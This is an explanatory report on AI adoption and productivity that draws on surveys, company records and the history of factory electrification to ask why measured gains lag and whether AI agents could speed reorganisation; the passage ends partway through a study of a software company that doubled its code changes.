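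Next, the wholesaler has to connect its data. A customer who writes "the usual valves, but twenty this time" assumes that the reader knows their past orders, their discount and which valves the manufacturer has discontinued. The firm may keep that information in three unconnected systems and in one clerk's memory. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied businesses that use Claude through its API, which lets a firm's own software send requests to the model. They concluded that giving the model the right background information matters for complex work, and that the cost of modernising data may be what limits some firms' use of AI. The price of using the model seemed to matter less, since the tasks that businesses sent most often tended to cost more than rarer ones.

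The firm then has to change how it works. If a clerk still checks every line of every order, the software only speeds up the typing. The firm would gain more by letting the software send routine orders straight to the warehouse overnight, but that would require new warehouse shifts and a new van timetable.

The clerks need retraining too, because spotting the few orders the model got wrong is a different skill from typing. Managers also have to explain what they want. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Christos Makridis, who found that workers were more likely to use AI often if they clearly understood their employer's plan for it.

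Finally, the firm has to decide whether the clerk, the sales manager or the IT department is responsible if the software sends 400 valves instead of 40, and how large an order the software may release without a person's approval. Yu and colleagues suggest that worries about risk and accountability are one reason tools developed by a firm's IT staff may see little use elsewhere in the firm.

The wholesaler has to do this in stages. It must connect the data before it can learn how often the model makes mistakes, and it needs to know that before it can sensibly set a limit on unapproved orders.

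### Electric motors in old factories

American factories took about four decades to get large gains from electricity, for similar reasons. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which he wrote to persuade economists that the history of electric power could help them understand computers. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

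*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine drove a steam-powered factory. The engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the sequence of the work. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even if workers were using only a few machines, and a fault in the engine could stop the entire factory.

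Manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Steam was often still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power.

During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. The new layouts mattered more because managers could put related operations side by side and shut down one group while the others ran. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with workshops in six wings, which it would have struggled to power with belts from a central shaft.

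The greatest freedom came from giving each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily and run cranes through the space where the shafts had hung. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers using electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His evidence came from firms that chose to describe their results at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even a quarter of the reported gain would have been several times the saving on coal. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

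Other manufacturers took decades to follow. Individual motors needed five to seven times the total motor capacity of group drive, and most engineers in the 1890s advised against them except on the largest machines. One engineer was still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

The table sets the spread of motors against an index of output per hour that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick.

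| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | The largest source by 1920 | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a marginal source of power to the main one. Output per hour grew by a little over 1% a year in that period, then by more than 5% a year in the following decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to a new kind of factory designed around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

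Reorganisation accounts for only part of the delay. Large plants had good reason to keep their steam engines until power companies could supply electricity cheaply, whereas a firm today can rent a leading AI model at once. Factory owners also often needed a new building, which cost more than the changes to software, timetables and jobs that the plumbing wholesaler has to make. These differences suggest that firms will take less than forty years to reorganise around AI, but we can't tell how much less from the history of electric motors.

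### Whether better models would help

Narayanan uses factory electrification as a precedent in his slides, and expects AI to take decades to transform the economy. He and Kapoor think people learn to use AI at a fairly predictable pace, but changes to organisations, laws and institutions are much harder to predict because they often require many parties to agree. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They argue that such barriers lie outside the AI systems, so they would remain even if the models improved very quickly.

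Narayanan and Kapoor think safety also limits how doctors use AI, because malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices stop them from using it recklessly. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but the uses it counted included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. That share has probably risen since, because models have become much stronger.

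In risky work, caution can also slow the development of the technology. Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, and cites self-driving cars, which took decades. Developers needed cars on real roads to make them safe, but could not put many on the road until they were safe.

Yu and colleagues describe a model of this kind of caution, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which it is best to adopt a risky new technology gradually, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. If fear of mistakes is the main thing holding firms back, adoption could speed up sharply after a few years without a disaster, leaving regulators less time than "decades" suggests.

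I think Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest claim is that the barriers would remain even if models improved. Much of the wholesaler's work to adopt AI is needed only because models make mistakes. If a model misread only one order in 100,000, the firm could drop most of its checks, retrain fewer clerks and use a small insurance policy to settle who is responsible for errors. It would still have to deal with its scattered data and van timetable. Air traffic control is also an extreme case, because a government agency runs the American system without competitors, whereas a wholesaler that adopts AI too slowly can lose customers to a faster one. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the delay comes from unreliable AI, and that share surely differs between industries.

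### Few functions and simple tasks

In the Census Bureau's special survey from the winter of 2025–26, 57% of American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, mostly for office work. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 52% of adopters used AI in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Adopters were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing, the core of a manufacturer's or retailer's business.

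Workers' use of AI was similarly limited. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Of these firms, 65% used it for three or fewer such tasks. Two thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with their tasks. Among the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

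In the survey, firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in their operations to use it, tended to report better business performance and were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for both factors, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This is consistent with jobs changing when a firm reorganises rather than when an employee gets a chatbot. But the survey can't establish the direction of cause, because firms that are doing well can afford more experiments.

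The number of functions is also a crude measure of depth. A three-person business may have no more than three functions. An insurer that runs all its claims through AI would report one function, while a firm that uses a chatbot to write emails in six departments would report six.

### Fast growth among OpenAI's business customers

OpenAI's records suggest much faster change. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise's token output grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. Among firms that were already customers, output grew nearly fourfold, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

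The timing of the growth is more useful than its speed for judging integration. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whether they had signed up in 2024 or only a few months before the acceleration. If firms were deepening their use mainly by working through the steps that the plumbing wholesaler faces, use should have accelerated first among the early customers. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected all customers at once. Better models or new product features seem the most likely explanation. Coding agents, which write and run software largely on their own, account for little of the acceleration, because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced only a small part of the text.

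Among listed American companies, the median adopter of the product had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Adopters also tended to spend more on sales, administration and management in earlier years, which economists use as a rough measure of a firm's organisational abilities. That fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment, though the link was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Chatterji and colleagues left out technology and research-heavy industries. The largest firms were the most likely to buy the product but used it less per employee.

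Workers in these firms seem to use AI more for their own individual tasks than as part of redesigned processes. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing with ChatGPT in a given week, and messages fell mostly into the same few categories in every industry. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm. Managers and executives, who have the authority to redesign processes, sent fewer than average, though an executive might reorganise a department without sending any messages.

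OpenAI was studying its own customers, and it benefits commercially from evidence that they use its product more and more. The two university professors among the authors took part as paid contractors. Outside researchers cannot check the records, which omit work on personal accounts, on other companies' models and through OpenAI's API. For the analysis of workers and tasks, Chatterji and colleagues excluded organisations that were no longer active six months after signing up. The growth figures therefore describe enthusiastic customers. These limits do not make the figures wrong, and Ramp's payment records also show heavy spending by a small group of firms.

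### Why both findings can be right

The Census survey counts the business functions in which a firm uses AI, while OpenAI's records measure how many tokens the firm generates. Suppose that 20 people in a firm's marketing department each had ChatGPT write 1,000 words a week in June 2025, and that nobody else at the firm used it. By March 2026, 40 people in marketing each have it write 2,000 words a week. The firm's token output has quadrupled, but on the Census form it still uses AI in one function.

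The two sources also cover different firms. The Census percentages mostly reflect small firms, while a total of tokens mostly reflects heavy users. The trade publication TechInformed similarly warns that the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. The Census Bureau asked its detailed questions between November 2025 and early 2026, so it would have missed most of the acceleration that OpenAI saw. A repeat of the survey today might find broader use.

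Together, these findings suggest that firms are using AI much more heavily where they already use it, and moving it into new parts of the business more slowly. Heavy use in one department can make a firm dependent on a supplier, but it is weak evidence that the firm has reorganised.

The API use that Appel and colleagues studied is a closer measure of integration, because someone has to build software to send the requests. In 77% of this business use, the software gave Claude a task to complete with little or no back-and-forth, compared with about half of conversations in the chat app. Some of that difference is inevitable, because back-and-forth serves little purpose when a program sends the requests. Anthropic, like OpenAI, studied its own customers and did not show what share of all firms had built such software.

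### Depth in companies' annual reports

Yu and colleagues tried to measure deep integration directly. They collected the annual reports that 510 companies, all recent members of the S&P 500, filed with the US securities regulator between 2016 and 2025. They chose these reports because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in them. They used a keyword search to find the paragraphs about AI, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score each company from 1 to 5 for each year, and then checked the scores by hand.

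| Score | Evidence in the annual report | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use, though the company may mention AI as a trend or risk | Everest, an insurer, expects new technology rules to raise its costs |
| 2 | The company is exploring AI or building up skills | Best Buy trains shop staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI works in particular products or processes | Fiserv, a payments company, uses it for customer service and against fraud |
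| 4 | AI is in full operation, and the company expects a financial result | FedEx links it to a programme to run more efficiently |
| 5 | AI is central to strategy and financial results, across the business | Meta uses it to rank content, sell advertising and develop products |

The share of companies with the top score of 5 rose from 3.1% in 2022 to 11.4% in 2025. Half of technology companies scored 5 in 2025, and they made up two thirds of all companies that did. Outside technology and finance, the share scoring 5 rose from 1% to 5.7%. About 85% of banks scored 3, the middle of the scale, and none scored 5. Almost half of the utilities reported no use of AI.

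The scores are plausible on average, and industry by industry they correlate well with Census and Ramp adoption rates (0.76 and 0.87). They are much less reliable for individual companies. Tyson Foods fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024, and the stock exchange operator Nasdaq went from 3 to 5 and back to 3 over three years. A company is unlikely to build AI into its core operations and remove it within a year, so some of these changes must come from how the company worded its report. Netflix scored 1 every year, although it is well known for using machine learning to recommend films.

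The top score also mixes companies that use AI with companies that sell to AI developers. Amphenol, which makes connectors and cables, went from 1 to 5 in two years, probably because data centres were buying its products. This problem mostly affects technology companies, so the 5.7% for other industries is the better guide to how many firms have reorganised. It could still be too high, because a company can move from 3 to 4 just by telling investors how much money it expects AI to save. The law discourages false statements, but companies can still choose what to emphasise.

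Yu and colleagues also looked at how profit varies with the scores. Their main estimate compares each company with itself over time and with other companies in the same year. Outside technology, it shows a J-curve in profits rather than productivity. Companies at score 3 had net profit margins about 2.7 percentage points lower than companies at score 1, while those at score 5 had margins 12.6 points higher.

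The dip shrank to 1.7 points, small enough to be chance, when Yu and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole sector in a given year. Technology companies showed no clear dip. The gain at the top is suspiciously large, because the average margin across all companies was only 12%, so an effect of that size would roughly double it. The estimate is also based on just 19 companies outside technology. Profitable firms can more easily afford ambitious AI projects, which would produce the same pattern even if AI had added nothing to profits. Yu and colleagues describe their results as correlations. They found no link between deeper adoption and revenue per employee.

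A rough estimate from the scores is that large companies take more than four years to move from using AI somewhere to running it in full operation. Outside technology and finance, 16.6% of companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, while the share scoring 3 or more was already 22.7% in 2021.

By 2025, 64% of these companies scored 3 or more. If the same gap persists, the share scoring 4 or 5 will not reach 64% until after 2029. The gap may be shrinking, since companies in 2021 were working with older kinds of machine learning that each needed their own data and specialists. The share scoring 4 or 5 grew by 52% in 2025, and at that rate it would reach 64% around the end of 2028. But its growth had slowed to that rate from 107% in 2023 and 76% in 2024. Most companies will file their reports for 2026 in early 2027, which will show whether the slowdown has continued.

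## From time saved to measured productivity

Firms that have not redesigned any core process can still gain from AI if it saves their workers time. Whether the saved time raises measured national productivity depends on what people do with it.

Suppose a chatbot writes first drafts of flat descriptions for a clerk at a letting agency, cutting the time the clerk spends on them from two hours a day to one. The clerk could use the spare hour to list more flats, which would raise the agency's output. But national output would rise only if landlords had more flats to let, not if the agency took the listings from a competitor.

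The clerk could also write better descriptions, so that fewer tenants visit flats that don't suit them. Tenants benefit, but landlords pay the same fee, so the agency's revenue does not change, and statisticians estimate output mostly from revenue. Or the clerk could work at a gentler pace. Measured productivity would not rise, because it is output divided by hours at work, and the clerk is still at work for eight hours. The saved hour could also be lost if, for example, a colleague has to check the chatbot's descriptions for errors.

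Finally, the agency could decide not to replace a clerk who leaves. It would then let the same number of flats with fewer hours of work, and measured productivity would rise.

Some saved time can't show up in productivity figures. American statisticians value the output of public schools largely by what the schools cost to run, so a teacher who marks essays in half the time adds nothing to measured output. The headline US productivity figure leaves out government.

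Who gets the saved time also depends on how AI entered the firm. If the clerk brought the chatbot from home, the manager may not know that there is any time to reassign. Consumer uptake does most to speed up this bottom-up route, where employers are least able to turn saved time into output. Even firms that supply the tools have often done no more than that. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives told Axios most companies had not worked out what to do after giving their staff access to AI.

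### Multiplying the fractions

A rough estimate of AI's effect on output per hour multiplies three numbers:

gain = share of workers using AI × share of their time that it saves × fraction of that time that becomes output

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* reports that 37.4% of Korean workers surveyed in mid-2025 had used generative AI for work in the past week, and that it saved these users an average of 3.8% of their working time. Multiplying the two figures gives a saving of 1.4% of all working time. Output per hour would rise by about 1.4% if workers turned all of that time into output, and by about 0.5% if they turned a third of it.

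American data allow a check that does not rely on workers' own estimates of time saved. Bick and colleagues found that Americans spent 5.2% of all work hours using AI in early 2026. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experimental evidence in *AI and jobs* and put productivity gains at 15 to 30% in field experiments, in which people use AI in their real jobs. If an hour with AI produces what used to take 1.15 to 1.3 hours, using AI for 5.2% of work hours saves 0.8 to 1.6% of all working time.

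| Estimate | Share of all working time saved | Output gain if all of it becomes output | Output gain if a third does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, mid-2025 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| United States, 15% gain per hour with AI | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| United States, 30% gain per hour with AI | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

These gains are cumulative since ChatGPT's release. For the United States, they come to between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points a year. The estimates may be too high, because over 70% of the experiments in the review tested simple, well-defined tasks, and natural experiments, which compare workers or firms that happened to get AI with others that did not, generally find smaller gains. They could also be too low, because they count only faster work on existing tasks and leave out new products and redesigned processes, which produced most of the gain from electric motors.

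Once the share of time saved stops rising, productivity stays higher but AI no longer adds to its growth. For AI to add a percentage point to annual productivity growth, the share of work hours spent with AI would have to rise by about 3.3 points a year, assuming a 30% gain per hour and that all the saved time becomes output. If only a third becomes output, the share would have to rise by 10 points a year, about twice the total share American workers had reached by early 2026. New users who open a chatbot for a few minutes a week add almost nothing to that share.

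### What Korean workers did with the time

The Korean survey, funded by the Bank of Korea, covered 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. For each task they did, workers estimated how AI had changed their hours and how much they now produced, with their output before using AI set at 100.

Time savings averaged 3.8% but varied widely. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20%, and some took longer than before. One task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's savings. Less experienced workers saved more.

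Workers who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between the two was 0.008. If all the saved time became output, output would rise by about 1% for each 1% of time saved. The survey's estimate, adjusted for age, education and occupation, was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way, which suggests that at most a third of the saved time became output. Errors in recalling hours would push this estimate towards zero, so the true fraction could be higher.

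A more serious problem is that the survey can miss workers who used all the time they saved to produce more. Someone who used to write ten reports a week and now writes twelve in the same hours would report no time saved and 20% more output. Someone who still writes ten and finishes early would report time saved and no more output. A mix of such workers would produce a correlation between time saved and output near or below zero, even if AI had raised output considerably. The finding therefore shows that people who saved time did not also produce more, but it does not show that AI left output unchanged.

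In the survey, 36.1% of users said their output had fallen, and about 40% of them gave unfamiliarity with the tools as the reason. The survey report predicts that output will improve as workers gain experience.

The survey's central conclusion is that workers took their gains mainly as "on-the-job leisure", meaning an easier working day. Consistent with this, time savings went with higher job satisfaction even when output was flat. But the share of the working day users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points. If users were actively working for 85% of the day, a 3.8% cut in that time would free about 3.2% of the day, so the extra leisure would account for only about 40% of the saved time. The rest may have gone into other tasks or shorter days.

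The 3.8% average time saving among users is uncertain. Professionals saved more time than any other occupational group, yet their average was about 2.8%. The occupational figures may include people who didn't use AI, which could explain the gap. If the true average for users were 2.8%, the saving across all Korean workers would fall from 1.4% to about 1%.

Korea is a useful test case because its workers took up AI early. Its overall adoption is about twice the American level. The gap is smaller for use at work in the previous week, which Bick, Blandin and Deming also measured. The Korean rate for such use was roughly one and a half times the American one, and the Korean figure is from half a year later. Korea was ahead on both measures, but its early lead in use had not clearly become a lead in output.

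### What executives report

Executives should know better than workers whether AI has raised their firm's sales. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

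The paper's October 2026 revision raises the share of firms using AI by nine points to 78%, according to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work. Some of that increase may reflect a different mix of countries rather than higher adoption, since Allen had already reported 78% for American firms in November 2025.

In the revision, executives estimate that AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, or about 0.6% in total. If roughly nine in ten firms still saw no effect, the others must have gained around 5.5% on average. The 0.6% total is within the range the multiplication gives for the United States if between a third and all of the saved time becomes output, though the two estimates cover different populations.

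Executives expect AI to add three times as much, 0.6 points a year, over the next three years. In the March version, they expected a total productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, and American executives expected 2.25%. About half of the 1.4% was expected to come from producing more (0.8%) and half from employing fewer people (0.7%). Employees in the same study expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

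These forecasts rest on limited experience. The executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and most had seen no effect at their own firms. But they also decide how much their firms will invest, so their expectations partly reflect their own plans.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) separately surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, and found positive productivity gains that varied by sector. The executives reported that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the revenue growth they reported implied a gain of only 0.6% (*AI Survey Appendix*). For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0%, while their revenue forecasts implied 1.8%.

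The letting agency would show a gap like the one between 1.8% and 0.6% if its clerk wrote better descriptions or worked at a gentler pace. The finance chief would see the work getting done faster, but revenue would hardly change. Optimism could also explain some of the gap, since it is easier to say that AI has made staff more productive than to identify the extra sales. The median firm's implied gain was zero in both years, so a minority of firms accounts for the average.

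Firms can also use saved time to hire less, but few American firms say they have. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 supplement reported that AI had not changed their total employment, up from 94.6% two years earlier. That share rose even though adoption grew a great deal between the two surveys.

In Danish payroll records, by contrast, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their earlier employment trends by late 2025 than firms that had not adopted it (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, 2026). The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying staff off. In occupations exposed to AI, employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others. The small adopters employ too few people to affect national employment.

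If the Danish adopters sold as much as they would have otherwise, their output per worker was about 12% higher. Time savings alone can't easily explain a change that large. If everyone at a firm saved 3.8% of their time, as Korean users did, the firm could do the same work with 3.8% fewer people, not 11% fewer. Either these early adopters used AI much more effectively than the average Korean worker, or something else was also holding back their hiring. For example, firms that expected weak business may have been more eager to try AI in 2023. Payroll records can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include sales.

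### Britain's new adopters

A British government survey gives an early view of reported gains during rapid AI adoption. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the second wave in October 2026, based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. The share of businesses using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Half of the adopters reported productivity increases, which they called modest. Costs had fallen for 24% of adopters, risen for 9% and not yet changed for 64%.

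These answers are only slightly more favourable than those of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* when both cover all firms. In Britain, 16% of businesses (half of 32%) reported a gain, while 11% of executives in the four countries reported some effect on productivity.

Rapid adoption can lower the share of adopters that report gains even if no firm does worse than before. Since adoption doubled, at least half of the adopters interviewed in 2026 must have started within the past year or so. Suppose 70% of the firms that used AI in 2025 reported gains, and the same share still did in 2026. For the overall figure to be 50%, only about 30% of the newcomers could have reported gains. If 60% of the earlier adopters reported gains, 40% of the newcomers would have.

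New adopters would plausibly report smaller benefits, because they have had less time to learn and because a doubling of adoption in one year probably drew in firms with less to gain, as threshold models of adoption predict. Much of the use was also shallow. Most firms relied on simple tools, especially for generating text, and 81% of current and prospective users named administration as an area of use. Only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

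But earlier adopters may also have lost enthusiasm as the novelty wore off. Each wave also interviewed a new sample, so chance could account for a drop of up to about five points. Splitting the adopters by when they started would show which explanation is right.

The share of all businesses that gain from AI is a better guide to its economic effect than the share of adopters that gain. Only 16% of businesses used AI in 2025, so at most 16% could have reported a gain. In 2026 about 16% did. The share of all businesses that gained therefore cannot have fallen, even if the share of adopters that gained did.

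### The productivity J-curve

Small gains now are consistent with large ones later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why with their theory of the productivity J-curve, which is about investment that statisticians don't count.

Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a van or a software package as investment, which is part of the economy's output. But when staff spend months cleaning up customer records, retraining and redesigning the work, statisticians record their hours and not what they made. The firm's productivity then seems to have fallen, because the same number of people sold less, even though they built something that will be useful for years.

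The plumbing parts wholesaler wants AI to handle emailed orders. Suppose its staff work 100 hours a week and process one order an hour. The table shows one version of the project that succeeds and one that the firm abandons after two years.

| Year | Hours on reorganisation | Hours on orders | Orders if the project succeeds | Orders if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
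| 1 | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 112 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 112 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first two years. In the successful version this is misleading, because the staff were as productive as ever but spent some of their time building a new order process. From the third year the figures overstate productivity, because the 12% gain is partly the return on the hours spent building the process. Statisticians never recorded the process as an asset, so they count all of that return as greater efficiency.

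For a whole economy, the relationship is roughly

measured growth = true growth − (i × growth in uncounted investment) + (u × growth in uncounted assets)

Here i is uncounted investment relative to output, and u is the share of output that the uncounted assets produce. When a technology is new, uncounted investment grows very quickly from a low base while firms have built few assets, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the assets keep accumulating, and measured growth is too high.

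The two versions of the wholesaler's project look identical until the third year. AI investment is rising, but that doesn't distinguish them, since firms also invest in projects that fail. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, 74% more than in 2025, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900, up from $672, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). In the finance chiefs' survey, the median firm invested $2,000 in total in 2025 and planned to invest $35,000 in 2026.

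The same spending figures limit how large a gain the J-curve could be hiding. American executives expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, according to Orrell. That is about 1% of an American worker's annual output, which is very roughly $190,000. If firms also devoted staff time worth the same amount to uncounted reorganisation, measured productivity would be about 1% too low. That is enough to hide most of the time savings in even the highest of the earlier estimates, but not a boom of 5 or 10%. To hide a boom that large, the uncounted work would have to be worth many times what firms spend on AI.

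Another weakness of the theory is that it sets no date for the upturn, so its supporters can explain away disappointing figures for a long time. It is easier to test on individual firms. If the theory is right, firms that began reorganising in 2023 should pull ahead before those that began in 2025. Yu and colleagues found a dip and a later rise in the profits of large companies outside technology, but the evidence for the rise came from 19 companies. The executives' forecast of 0.6 points a year offers another test, because researchers can ask them in 2029 what happened.

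### Industry patterns and national figures

Recent American productivity statistics show little sign of AI. Total factor productivity measures the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra workers, hours, machines and software. A version that also adjusts for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to a CIO Dive report on an analysis of 490,000 earnings-call transcripts. But nearly 15% of the sentences about productivity on those calls mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

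Output per hour has done better. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) write that American productivity growth has risen in recent years. They think the causes mostly predate generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. More data centres and computers per worker can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity, so the two measures can diverge during an investment boom.

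Neither series could confirm or rule out the gains executives report. Productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, for reasons such as recessions and shifts of workers between industries. An extra 0.2 points a year would be too small to detect amid that variation.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that productivity had grown faster in industries whose workers reported saving more time with AI. This is consistent with saved time turning into output, and is some evidence that workers don't keep all of the gains as leisure.

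But industries that save a lot of time with AI differ from others in many ways. Software firms use AI far more than hotels do, and they already had skilled staff, digital records and rapidly improving products before ChatGPT existed. The pandemic also affected the two very differently, so comparing each industry with its own earlier trend only partly solves the problem. Causation could run the other way if fast-growing industries have more money to spend on AI. And with a few dozen industries at most, one or two unusual ones can produce much of the pattern.

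The size of the productivity gaps between industries helps check whether saved time can explain them. Suppose workers in finance save 2% of their hours with AI and workers in hotels save 0.5%. If they turned all of that time into output, productivity would rise about 1.5 percentage points more in finance than in hotels. If the gap were 5 points instead, saved time could explain less than a third of it.

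A correlation across industries also doesn't measure AI's effect on national productivity. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, say by 1%, the correlation would be zero. Conversely, advertising agencies could use AI to win customers from newspapers, raising their own productivity and lowering the newspapers', with no gain overall.

Tracking individual firms would avoid several of these problems. Denmark already links firms' answers about AI to monthly payroll records. Adding each firm's sales would show whether the small firms that hired less after 2023 kept selling as much with fewer people or were shrinking.

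## Whether AI could shorten its own lag

Factory owners took about four decades to reorganise around electric motors. Unlike motors, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, can do some of the reorganising themselves. If they do enough of it, the lags of earlier technologies will be a poor guide to how long AI takes to change the economy.

### The case that past lags mislead

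The plumbing parts wholesaler has to connect three systems before AI can handle its emailed orders. An AI agent can write much of the connecting software, test it on last year's orders and fix what fails. It can also read two years of emails and draft a list of the special arrangements that only one clerk remembers. Once the system is running, the agent can do part of a new clerk's training, for example by explaining why it held back an order for 400 valves.

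Upgrading is also cheaper than it was for factories, which often needed a new building. When a better model comes out, the wholesaler can keep its existing connections to its records and switch by changing a setting and rerunning its tests. The first integration may take a year, but later upgrades could take days.

An industry can also change without its existing firms changing. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the Second Thoughts blog, sets out this argument on behalf of people who expect rapid change. Nimble startups, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI early and outcompete more cautious firms. For example, a wholesaler founded this year has no old systems to connect.

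Such newcomers would also take time to displace existing firms. If they began with 2% of a market and their share grew by 30% a year, they would hold about 28% after ten years. If their share doubled every year, they would pass 60% within five years.

The case that AI could shorten its own lag is weakest where nobody has written down how a firm works. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. An agent can't read what was never written down. It could interview a clerk, but the clerk may forget unusual cases or see little reason to help automate their own job.

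### Why forecasters can't settle it

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three questions that divide forecasters of artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. As an argument for fast diffusion, they cite a model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of mental work speeds up further automation. As reasons diffusion could be slow, they list regulatory approval, legal liability, political backlash, and the time needed to build robots and factories.

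The experiments they cite don't clearly support either side. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within the model's abilities, and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Firms that judge AI by asking their staff could therefore mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

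Sarma and colleagues conclude that this question is harder to resolve step by step than the other two. It may not be answerable until much more capable systems run into real barriers. Software development is the closest available test, because AI agents are strongest there and few regulations restrict them. If AI can't shorten its own lag in software, it is unlikely to do so in insurance or hospitals.

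### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

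The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, according to He and colleagues, whereas it would probably have shrunk if people had gamed the public target, for example by cutting one change into three. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, so the added code was not obviously worse.

AI may not have caused the whole doubling. He and colleagues found a gain of roughly 1.5 times when they compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI. The gain also grew with use. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI. The heaviest users eventually reached about three times their earlier output, while light users gained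 nothing.

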